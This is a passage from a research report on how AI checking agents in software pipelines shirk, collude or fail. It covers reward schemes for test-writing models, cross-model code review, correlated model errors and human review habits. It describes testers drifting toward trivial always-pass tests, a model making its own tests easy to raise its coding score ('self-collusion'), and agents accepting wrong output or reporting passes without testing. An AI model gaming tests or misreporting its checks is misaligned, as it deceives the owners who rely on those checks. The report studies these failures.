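It is also unclear how much the controller's choices helped. It used each of the eight settings between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their value were nearly equal. Choosing settings at random would have produced a similar mix, so the benefit may have come from varying the settings. Each method was run only once, so repeated runs would help to settle this, as would a run with random choices. The experiment had a single auditor. Agarwal and colleagues name free riding as a danger when there are several auditors, but did not test for it.

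### Testers that learn to accept everything

A testing agent can write plenty of tests without checking much. For example, a test that a shop's discounted price is a number would pass for almost any version of the code. If a developer rewards the tester whenever correct code passes its tests, that test earns the full reward and is far easier to write than one that catches a negative price.

CURE, a method from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trains one model to write both code and tests while avoiding this problem. For each task, the model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests, and the researchers run every solution against every test. Trusted tests supplied with the task determine which solutions are correct. A generated test that passes every correct solution earns a point for each wrong one it rejects. A test that fails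 any correct solution loses a point for each wrong one it accepts. With ten correct solutions and six wrong ones, the rewards are:

| What the test does | Reward for passing correct code | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts the 10 correct ones and rejects 4 wrong ones | 1 | 4 |
| Rejects a correct one and accepts all 6 wrong ones | 0 | −6 |
| Rejects all 16 | 0 | 0 |

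The reward comes from a calculation about choosing the solution that passes the most tests. Let *t* be the share of tests that are correct, *a* the chance that a wrong solution passes a correct test, and *b* the chance that it passes an incorrect one. On average, a correct solution gains a lead over a wrong one of

*μ* = *t*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *t*)*b*

per test. If *μ* is positive, adding tests makes the choice more and more reliable. CURE's reward aims to raise *μ*, whereas the simple reward raises only *t*.

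On a 14B model, the simple reward led to *a* = 42.2% and *b* = 14.7%, and CURE's reward led to 36.5% and 9.1%. If 70% of tests were correct under both rewards, the simple reward would require about a third more tests for the same reliability. That is a real loss, but the tester is still far from accepting everything. Across the 7B and 14B models, CURE raised the share of correct programs by 5.3 percentage points on the first attempt, and by 9.0 points when generated tests were used to choose the best of 16.

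Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, calls the drift towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse" and rewards a test for how much its result reveals about whether a program is correct. A test that every program passes reveals nothing, so it earns no reward. A test that only wrong programs pass would reveal a lot, so the method also requires passing to correlate with correctness. The method raised first-attempt accuracy by 5.8 points for a 7B model and 7.1 for a 14B model.

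When one model writes both the code and the tests, and can see the code while writing the tests, it can also raise its coding score by making the tests easy. This gain can offset any loss in its score as a tester. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this self-collusion in *Code-A1*. They instead train two separate models with opposed rewards, so the code writer's reward rises when its code passes the tests and the tester's rises when the code fails. They use a reference solution to check which tests are valid. Rewarding only validity produced trivial tests and rewarding only difficulty made training unstable, so they weighted the two equally.

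Training against this tester led to slightly higher average coding scores than training on tests written by people. The smallest model scored 57.0% rather than 56.2%, and the largest scored 70.7% rather than 70.4%. When the tester could not see the code, the smallest model's score as code writer on one set of problems fell from 72.7% to 68.7%.

The evidence that opposed rewards produce more thorough tests is mixed. The largest tester trained with opposed rewards wrote correct tests more often than a single model trained in both roles. But with five tests, it rejected 53.1% of deliberately altered programs, while the single model rejected 55.6%. The single model could not see the code when writing tests, which prevented collusion, so the comparison doesn't show how common collusion would have been if it had seen the code.

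When rewards are opposed, the tester has little reason to rely on the code writer, because the tester gets a higher reward when the code fails. But the method needs a reference solution for every task, and the shop has none for a feature it is still building.

### Agents that did not train together

In most pipelines, the owner has prompted the agents but not trained them together. While a model's weights stay fixed, it can't gradually learn to skim through either the division by turns or the penalty paradox. In the maths experiment, both agents contributed before training. The owner could still cause something like the paradox, since they might see few defects and rewrite the prompts so that the agents spend fewer tokens on checking.

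Agents may also keep habits from earlier training, and buyers seldom know what rewards a model's developer used. The instruction against trivial responses only partly restored the reasoning agent's influence, so a prompt may not be enough to stop an agent from skimming.

Useful skills can also carry over to new partners. A tester that Wang, Yang and colleagues trained with CURE helped two OpenAI models that had not trained with it. Using its tests instead of the model's own to choose among 16 programs raised accuracy by 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.8 points for GPT-4.1-mini. Agarwal and colleagues combined solvers and auditors from different stages of their adaptive run. The average value to the owner was 0.165 across all combinations and 0.173 for partners from the same stage, so the agents did not depend on one particular partner. But they all came from a single run, which makes this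 a weaker test than pairing them with an unfamiliar model.

Prompted agents can produce weak tests even without joint training. *CoSPlay* (2026) improves code and tests while a model is in use. It replaces tests that only a few candidate programs pass, because such a test may contain the same mistake as those programs. It also replaces tests that give every program the same result, though a test that every program fails may have exposed a mistake they all share. The shop could similarly run each of its testing agent's tests on several versions of a change, including a deliberately broken one, and replace those that pass on all of them.

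## Experiments on adding a second checking agent

When a second checker skims, the only additional defects missed are those it would have found by checking carefully. If there are few of these, even eliminating shirking entirely would achieve little. Most experiments on second checkers ask a model to check without mentioning a partner, so they give a rough idea of how many more defects could be caught if the checker didn't shirk.

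### One coding agent reviewing another

Xiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems, and then had each model review both sets. The reviewer read the problem and the draft but could not run anything. It then had to submit a final program, which could be the unchanged draft. The researchers used hidden tests to determine which programs were correct.

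| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

Review helped a lot when Codex had written the draft. Of Codex's 33 wrong programs, Claude fixed 26 when it was the reviewer, and Codex fixed 21 when it was. But each model fixed only 3 of Claude's 10 wrong programs, and Codex broke 13 of Claude's correct ones.

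A different model did not always review a draft better than the model that wrote it. Claude's review of Codex's drafts left six more programs correct than Codex's own review, but the paper reports no significance test for this gap. Codex's review of Claude's drafts did significantly worse than Claude's own. Claude was the better reviewer in both cases, and it was also the better programmer. The results therefore suggest that the more capable model should review, but they can't show whether using a different model helps in itself.

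It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reviewing. Claude solved 106 problems alone and 104 when it started from Codex's drafts, so it could have ignored the drafts and done about as well. Codex's review of its own work is better evidence that reviewing helped, because its reviewed programs solved 84% of the problems, while a fresh attempt would probably have solved about 72% again.

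The instructions may have caused some of the damage, because they made every reviewer submit a program. After reading a few cases, Xiang and colleagues thought that helpful reviews tended to repair one flaw, while harmful ones replaced a working design. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to change anything.

A team that could use either model would do better to have Claude write the solutions alone than to have it review Codex's drafts. Claude alone solved 91% of the problems at $0.23 each, compared with 90% at $0.44 each when it reviewed Codex's drafts.

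### When a different model checks better

Claude may have gained nothing from reviewing itself because it had already checked its work while writing. It took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for Codex. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found signs of the same effect in open models. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, and these models gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own answers.

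The study covered 37 models and nine sets of tasks in maths, logic and general knowledge, but no programming. It measured a checker's value by supposing that a model keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one. With enough attempts, accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct, so the gain is

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

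Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker accepts 60% of wrong answers, the gain falls to 9 points.

Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Gains also shrank as the solver's and checker's answers became more similar.

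This supports using a different model as the checker, and the evidence is broader than a single pair of models can give. However, when a strong model checks other families, it often checks weaker models, which make more mistakes that are probably easier to spot. That may explain part of its larger gain.

### How often models make the same mistake

A defect gets past two checkers only if both fail to report it, so the important measure is how often they fail on the same change. When one agent writes and another reviews, the reviewer is also likely to think a mistake is correct if it would have made the same one.

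Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

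Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the key contained some of the same mistakes they made.

The overlap can be larger in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

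Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option may tempt almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models' answers to estimate how much agreement each question would produce on its own, and adjusts for it. The adjustment helps in understanding the models but doesn't matter for the shop, which loses just as much when both checkers miss a defect because it is hard to find as when they miss it because they are similar.

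### Programs that fail together

A study of programming found a similar overlap in failures, although its models wrote code rather than reviewing it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 contest problems and compared which tests each program failed. Two programs that each fail 4 of 20 tests would share 0.8 failures on average if their failures were independent. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than independence would predict, and on extreme inputs about 72% did.

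The researchers then let three programs vote on each output. Voting achieved 43% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and only 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Using five programs did not increase either share by more than one percentage point.

Using different prompts was no substitute for using different models. The researchers asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach, but this made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Two copies of a model may therefore miss much the same defects even if their owner gives them different instructions.

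The choice of models mattered more. On a scale where zero means independent failures, the least similar pair scored 0.80, while pairs of weaker models scored up to 2.40. Stronger models had more distinctive failures. Kim and colleagues used a different measure and found that accurate models agree more on wrong answers. Both findings can hold, because two models can fail on different problems and still tend to give the same wrong answer when both fail.

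In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote software for the same missile-defence specification. Of the agents' programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Across a million further inputs, at least two of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

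Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle containing three points, but instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it occurred in all three programming languages. A testing agent that made the same mistake would write tests that the faulty programs pass.

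Voting still helped, since single programs failed on 387 inputs on average and groups of three failed on 131. But one program failed on 10,469 inputs, and without it the average for single programs would have been 173. Voting therefore worked very well against one unusually bad program, but much less well against the mistake that many programs shared.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

A testing agent has to decide what the right output is before it can test for it. If it infers this from the code, it may treat a defect as the intended behaviour. In the shop, it might see that two 60% discounts produce a negative price and write a test that requires a negative price.

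In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured how often tests written from faulty code copy the bug. They took 318 faulty pieces of code from real Java projects, along with the corrected versions, and had 11 models write tests from each version. They then ran every test on both versions. A test copied the bug if it passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one, and caught the bug if the results were reversed.

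When the models saw faulty code, 3.8% of their tests copied the bug and 3.0% caught it. When they saw corrected code, 0.5% copied the bug and 8.5% would have caught it. Most tests did neither, because the two versions behave the same on most inputs. Showing the models faulty code reduced the share of tests that catch the bug by 5.5 percentage points, a larger change than the 3.3-point increase in tests that copy it.

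The researchers also had the model read the faulty code and write a short description of what the code should do, then replaced the code with that description. The table gives averages for the 318 pieces of code.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Bugs caught by at least one test | Bugs copied by at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 45 | 62 |
| Faulty code and description | 52 | 61 |
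| Neither, only the surrounding code | 55 | 29 |
| Description without the faulty code | 73 | 48 |

Models did worse when they saw the faulty code than when they saw neither the code nor a description. Adding a description helped only a little if they could still see the code. Models that wrote a larger share of useful tests from corrected code also tended to copy more bugs from faulty code, so using more capable models may not be enough to solve the problem.

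The shop could have its testing agent write tests from the original request before it reads the changed code. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, but the original request should be a better guide than a description derived from faulty code. The gain may be small, though. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that giving models a plain-language description of the intended behaviour might help slightly, and that people still had to examine the tests.

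Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, would not reveal the problem, because a test can run a faulty line and expect the wrong result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found only a weak relation between coverage and catching a bug when models wrote the tests from faulty code.

Model-written tests can catch more bugs than tests written by people. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests by models with relevant context from the project caught 69% of 29 real bugs, while general-purpose tests by people caught 17%. But a testing agent that outperforms people can still catch few defects that the reviewing agent misses, if both infer correct behaviour from the same faulty code.

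### Verifiers that each judge one aspect

Earlier calculations showed that giving each checker its own part of the job can remove the incentive to shirk. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) tested a similar division of work in *Multi-Agent Verification*, using a pool of 20 verifiers. Each used one of two small models and was told to check one aspect of an answer, such as its logic, factual accuracy or handling of unusual cases. For each type of task, the researchers selected the verifiers that had worked best on practice questions.

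A model wrote 16 answers to each question, every verifier approved or rejected each answer, and the researchers picked the answer with the most approvals. For comparison, they also picked the most common answer without verifiers. The table shows the percentage correct for the two strongest models that wrote answers.

| Tasks | Gemini 1.5 Pro: one answer | Most common of 16 | Verifiers' choice | GPT-4o: one answer | Most common of 16 | Verifiers' choice |
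|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 64.7 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 68.3 | 77.3 | 76.3 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 68.0 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 45 | 45 | 49 | 54 | 59 | 59 |
| Short Python programs (HumanEval) | 84 | 84 | 88 | 94 | 95 | 92 |

The verifiers improved accuracy over a single answer by 8 percentage points on maths for both models, and by 2 to 5 points on general knowledge and science. On programming, Gemini gained 4 points and GPT-4o lost 2, though with 100 problems these changes amount to only a few programs.

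Much of the improvement came from having 16 answers to choose from. For GPT-4o, the verifiers never did better than a simple vote for the most common answer. They helped some weaker models more. On the programming problems, they chose correctly 13 percentage points more often than the vote for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The evidence for dividing the work is even weaker. When the researchers replaced the varied verifiers with repeated runs of the best one, average accuracy for four models fell by 1.2 points on general knowledge and 1.5 on science. The varied verifiers also used different models and methods, so even this small drop may have nothing to do with judging separate aspects.

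In one of the paper's examples, a verifier assigned only to check unit conversions approved a wrong solution because the problem had no units to convert. Three other verifiers found the mistake and outvoted the first. An owner should therefore take a specialist's approval to mean only that the change has no problem of the type that specialist checks.

### Panels that must all agree

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can replace people as the usual reviewers of code. One objection is that a language model may approve a defect without showing any doubt. Monperrus's main answer is a panel of agents, possibly with different models and prompts, that must all agree before a change goes live. The paper presents no data on such panels.

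Requiring unanimity has an advantage over majority voting, because a single reviewer that notices something the others missed can stop the change. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly 98.4% of the time, much more often than the majority did. But a unanimity rule would also have stopped whenever a single weak model was wrong.

Suppose each reviewer in the shop example works diligently but also objects to 6% of sound changes. That is the rate at which Claude broke Codex's correct programs. It is only a stand-in for the false alarm rate, because breaking a program while rewriting it is not the same as raising a false alarm. The table gives the results for 1,000 changes, assuming reviewers object to sound changes independently of each other.

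| Reviewers who must all approve | Defects escaping if misses are independent | Defects escaping if 15% are invisible to all | Sound changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| 2 | 8 | 31 | 93 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 136 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 30 | 213 |

When the reviewers share a blind spot, the third reviewer stops about one more defect in every 2,000 changes and blocks about 85 more sound changes. If the reviewers also shared false alarms, they would block fewer sound changes, but using them would be closer to running one reviewer several times.

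Even a second reviewer may not be worth adding. If the two reviewers miss defects independently, the second gives the shop a net benefit of 600 units per 1,000 changes, where one unit is the effort of one diligent check. But it also blocks 45 more sound changes, so the benefit disappears if dealing with each one takes more than about 13 units. If each reviewer objects to 12% of sound changes, roughly the rate at which Codex broke Claude's correct programs, that limit is about 7 units.

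Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the same security flaws it tends to write, and recommends specialised reviewers for security. Giving reviewers different prompts is a less promising way to add variety, since prompts changed the failures so little in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment. Requiring unanimous approval also does nothing to discourage shirking, because one objection is enough to stop a change. The next section describes a unanimity rule that failed in practice.

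### Which second checker is worth having

Some evidence suggests that a second pass by the same model helps when the first pass was quick and left mistakes the model could recognise, as when Codex reviews its own drafts. There is little reason to expect the same benefit from a model that already checks its work carefully. Copies of one model also fail together more often than different models do.

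Using a different model for the second agent has the broadest support. Lu and colleagues found larger gains when the models came from different families, and Nogueira and colleagues found less overlap between programs written by different models. But the programming experiment showed less than half the benefit expected from independence, and a weaker reviewer can do more harm than good.

Having the second checker use a different method is the most promising option, but the evidence for it is indirect. METR's maintainers showed that careful reading can find problems that tests miss. A tester that works from the request can avoid copying mistakes from the code, though it can still share a reviewer's misunderstanding of the request. The shop therefore has most to gain from preventing shirking when an able reviewer from another model family works beside a tester that writes its tests before seeing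 the code. If both checkers are copies of a writing agent that already checks its own work, preventing shirking may gain the shop almost nothing.

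## What working pipelines and incident reports show

Records of real projects have an advantage over experiments because they capture people and agents doing their ordinary work. But they seldom show what a checker knew about the other checkers. A quick approval could come from shirking, deference, habituation or lack of skill, so identifying the cause usually requires other evidence from the record.

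### People who review agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how people reviewed changes that AI coding agents had submitted to open-source projects. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
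| Approvals | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requests for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

From the start to the end of each person's record, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and line comments fell by 22%. Between the first half and the second, the approval rate rose by less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The share of reviews with comments but no verdict fell from 60.9% to 52.0%, so about nine of the 14.5 points came from people approving where they would earlier have only commented.

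Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations. The changes did not get smaller over the period, so easier reviews are an unlikely cause. Reviewers also did not become more lenient in general. In January, people in the same projects approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of humans' changes. By June, the approval rate for humans' changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' changes.

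The hardest explanation to rule out is that the agents' code improved. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They argue that better code should make approvals rise with date, whereas approvals rose with each reviewer's experience. When 343 reviewers were analyzed separately, approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with date for 46%. But experience and date increase together for each reviewer, and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so this analysis can't separate the two effects well. Teams may also have learned to give their agents clearer tasks as they used them more.

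Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because comments fell as approvals rose, and fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose most. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept reading as carefully as before. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on. If the code had improved, reviewers who still read every line as carefully would also have approved more and commented less.

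Habituation could still plausibly explain the record, but the record doesn't support reliance on tests as an explanation, because the analysis did not compare changes that had passed automated tests with changes that had none. A steeper fall in scrutiny where tests ran than where they didn't would be evidence of shirking.

In another set of GitHub data, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that human review of agents' changes had become more common. Their paper, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, reports that over 50% of the agents' changes that projects merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human authors. This does not contradict the earlier finding, which concerns what reviewers do once they start a review, rather than whether anybody reviews a change, and covers mostly different months.

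For 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human authors' changes. Agents' changes therefore get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

### Reading code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to study how 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations read code during review. Each participant reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some stretches as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a stretch with the label and others saw the same stretch without it, so only the label differed.

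Participants looked at labelled code for longer. On a difficult stretch of 25 lines they spent an extra 15 seconds, or 60% more time, but the difference was negligible on very short or simple code. The researchers measured thoroughness by the length of the eye's jumps between resting points, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest scanning. Many participants said they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but the label did not change the length of their eye jumps.

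This result does not contradict Yu and colleagues. Each session lasted an hour, too short for attention to fade as it might over months of harmless changes, and the participants knew a device was recording their gaze. The result does count against the idea that people skim code simply because a machine wrote it.

The interviews after the experiment are more relevant to shirking. A software engineer with eight years' experience described glancing at the code for anything obviously stupid and said that otherwise, "I would depend on the test cases." This is close to admitting verification shirking, but the engineer was describing a habit, and the experiment supplied no tests.

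A developer with two years' experience took the opposite view of AI code, saying that tests and automatic style checks usually catch human developers' mistakes but that AI code might pass them and still be wrong. The developer spent about two minutes looking for logical errors in the first labelled stretch of one file. Both remarks fit the game between two checkers, in which one check substitutes for the other, because a person reads less of the code when the tests seem stronger.

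Khojah and colleagues also describe an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. Those reviewers may have been relying on the tests or checking whether the tests were any good.

These results don't show whether defects escaped, because the files contained planted faults but Khojah and colleagues did not score whether participants found them. The circuit-board experiment described earlier is a reason for caution, since some participants uncovered as much of each board as others did but noticed fewer defects.

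### What developers say about their own reviews

Besides the GitHub data, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and drew a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Language models attached short labels to passages in the sample. The researchers used the labels to build a model of what practitioners believe, largely by hand. It has 26 factors and 67 links between them.

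The most common explanation for cursory review is that agents write code faster than people can read it, so reviewers read less of each change. One writer said that engineers facing 200 agent-written changes in two weeks are "skimming, not reading." Others describe fatigue, or say that tidy, conventional-looking code makes reviewers less careful. In these accounts, reviewers lack time or trust the author too much, which can happen even when there is no second checker to rely on.

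In a few accounts that come closer to shirking, practitioners say that automated review makes human review shallower and weakens the team's sense of owning its code. One wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." Another claimed that reviews improve when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, which is consistent with the laboratory finding that people check more when they expect feedback on their own performance.

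Some teams have a policy of sending routine changes through automated checks alone and reserving human approval for risky ones. A reviewer who ignores a routine change under this policy isn't shirking, because the owner has decided which checker is responsible.

The sample is good evidence of what developers argue about, but not of how often those things happen. People who post about AI are more likely than most to be early adopters, some of the articles promote a product, and language models may have written part of the text. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues present their model as a set of claims for others to test.

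### Naming one reviewer

Meta tested the effect of making one person responsible for a review. Its engineers can ask a whole team to review a change, but only one person needs to approve it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that each member was leaving the review to someone else.

One experiment randomly divided about 12,500 authors into two equal groups. In one group, when an author assigned only a team, the system also named one person, picked at random from the three it ranked most suitable. Changes in that group spent 11.6% less time in review. Time in review includes only the time when a change is waiting for a reviewer or being reviewed, so delays by the author don't affect it.

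The time reviewers spent on each change did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so there was no sign that named reviewers rushed. One engineer objected that the named person would neglect other reviews, but Rigby and colleagues found no significant slowdown in changes that already had an individual reviewer.

Naming a person may not explain the whole improvement, because the system also chose somebody who knew the code. An earlier experiment in the same paper partly tests this. A better recommendation system put the eventual reviewer among its top three suggestions 73% of the time, up from 59%, but reviews did not get faster. However, authors clicked on a suggestion for only about 20% of changes, up from 17%, so the better system probably changed few of the actual reviewers. An experiment that named a random team member would separate the two effects.

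The result is good evidence that responsibility for starting a review is diffused among reviewers, much as in the volunteer's dilemma. It does not show that reviewers skim, since viewing time did not change and nobody counted escaped defects. At Meta, the harm is delay, because a change that everyone ignores waits until somebody approves it.

A software pipeline usually has no such delay, because it starts each agent in turn. The nearest equivalent would be a prompt telling two agents that "one of you" should check for security flaws. Naming the agent would remove that ambiguity, but Meta's experiment doesn't show how carefully the named agent would check.

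### Whether tests replace discussion

Continuous integration automatically builds and tests every change, usually before a person reviews it. If reviewers relied on the tests, they might comment less. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) describes a study that found continuous integration saved about one review comment per change.

Reviewers could write one fewer comment because a test has already caught a broken build or a misspelled name, which would be harmless. It would be a loss if the missing comment were about a defect that tests can't find, such as the deleted expiry check in the shop. A count of all comments doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

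Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, studied 578,000 records of automated builds and found that successful builds were more likely to bring new participants into a review. Projects that built often also reviewed more steadily over the years. One likely reason successful builds attract reviewers is that people wait for the tests before reviewing a change, since a failing change will need rewriting anyway. If shirking led people to skip reviews when tests passed, successful builds should attract fewer participants, which is the opposite of this finding. However, the finding doesn't show how carefully the participants read the changes.

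*The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) sorted 578 remarks by developers on whether continuous integration influences review. Developers said that it does in 335 remarks (58%) and that it doesn't in 87 (15%). Their most frequent explanation was automation, with 139 mentions, while they cited higher confidence in 43 remarks. Shirking would produce fewer comments and greater confidence, but so would a sensible division of labour.

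### Failure labels for teams of agents

For pipelines in which agents do the checking, the best-known classification of failures is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate problems, applies it to runs with newer models. It puts verification failures at 23.5% of all failures:

| Verification failure | Share of all failures |
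|---|---|
| The agent stops before finishing the task | 6.2% |
| The agent checks its output partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| The agent checks its output and wrongly accepts it | 9.1% |

Wrong acceptance was much more common in failed runs. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. The study concludes that verification failures strongly predict task failure, but part of that link is true by definition, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and submits it has wrongly accepted it.

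These labels describe what happened but not its cause. An agent that checks only part of its output may have run short of tokens, followed a vague prompt or not known what else to check. If it was checking its own work and had no partner, it can't have been relying on one.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds categories for agents that have different owners and keep private information. One is "filing on unchecked corroboration", in which an agent submits work based on outside support it has not checked. This is closer to deference than to shirking. The closest MAST category is incomplete verification, and according to the paper, the problem is more acute when agents have separate owners. Another category is "detection without consequence", in which a problem is detected but the outcome does not change. An owner who saw only the final approval could wrongly conclude that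 no agent had looked for the problem.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* recommends moving verification out of the language model and into ordinary program code. A fixed program runs every step of the check each time, though it can still check the wrong thing.

### Ten announced fixes

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, looked for cases where a tester reported a pass without having tested. They studied AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents build up a shared store of solved problems. A coordinating account there announces repairs to the shared code and marks them as passed. They found ten announcements that each named a specific repair, and compared them with the code.

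In six cases the repair was in the file that the announcement named. Lei and Lei conclude that 40% of the claims failed verification. Their own breakdown of the four failures is less alarming:

| Number of claims | What the recheck found |
|---|---|
| 2 | The repair was in a different file |
| 1 | The repair was in a file of the right name, in a folder outside the search |
| 1 | The code was present, and the researchers could not reproduce their own negative verdict |

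Some version of the claimed code therefore existed for all ten announcements. For the last of the four, it was in the file that the announcement named. Lei and Lei did not run any of the code, so the study can't show whether the repairs worked.

Another of their tests required that the file was last modified no earlier than the announcement, and three claims failed it. But an honest engineer repairs a file before announcing the repair, so the file would fail this test unless somebody edited it again later.

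The record is also less informative about AI than the title suggests. According to the paper's disclosure, the human author operated the coordinating account. The study mostly documents inaccurate reporting in a system that let the same account announce a repair and certify it. There was no second checker, so the account could not have shirked by relying on one. Lei and Lei warn that agents that read a false "pass" may drop their own precautions, which would be deference, but they report no case of it.

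### A panel that could not approve anything

A missing verdict can cause as much confusion as a false one. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system in which language models worked on an open mathematical problem, which is to find and prove the exact share of a two-way conversation that an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Whenever the system produced an apparently complete proof, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it, and all three had to approve. This is the unanimity rule discussed for code review in the previous section.

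Over three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694, twelve attempts reached the panel and none passed. In ten of them, the Claude reviewer returned no verdict. Eight times the system could not read the reviewer's output, and twice the connection to the model produced an error. The system recorded each of these failures as a refusal to approve, so those ten attempts could not have passed, however good the proof. Nothing alerted the researchers to this during the runs.

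The fault did not change any outcome here, because GPT rejected all twelve attempts and none would have passed even if Claude had answered every time. But a correct proof would probably have been rejected too, and the log would have shown it as an ordinary rejection.

This was a design fault, although in a summary of verdicts it would look like a reviewer rejecting everything without reading it. Xu and colleagues suggest recording abstentions separately from rejections and raising an alarm when a reviewer abstains. A pipeline with the opposite fault, storing a missing answer as approval, would produce a record that looks just like a skimmed review. An owner who suspects shirking should first confirm that the agent returned a verdict.

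The reviewers also differed in ability or standards. Gemini approved three of the twelve attempts, calling one rigorous and complete, and GPT rejected all three. With Gemini as its only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert judged the disputed attempts, but the problem remains open, and Xu and colleagues report no progress on it. Most likely, Gemini could not see the errors, since the reviewers worked in parallel and had no verdict to defer to. The study did not test whether Gemini would have read more carefully as sole reviewer, so it can't rule out shirking.

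The system also had a fault in how it collected useful intermediate results for later agents. Its library took them from reviews as well as proofs, and 24 of the 93 results added came from reviews that were refuting an argument. One reviewer had shown that a calculation gave 4/9, not 5/8, and the library stored this as a free-standing fact about the problem. When later agents consulted the library, 11.8% of its answers cited at least one of these results. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether they did harm. A testing agent that reads a reviewing agent's notes could go wrong in the same way if the notes omit the reason for an objection.

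### The CrowdStrike outage

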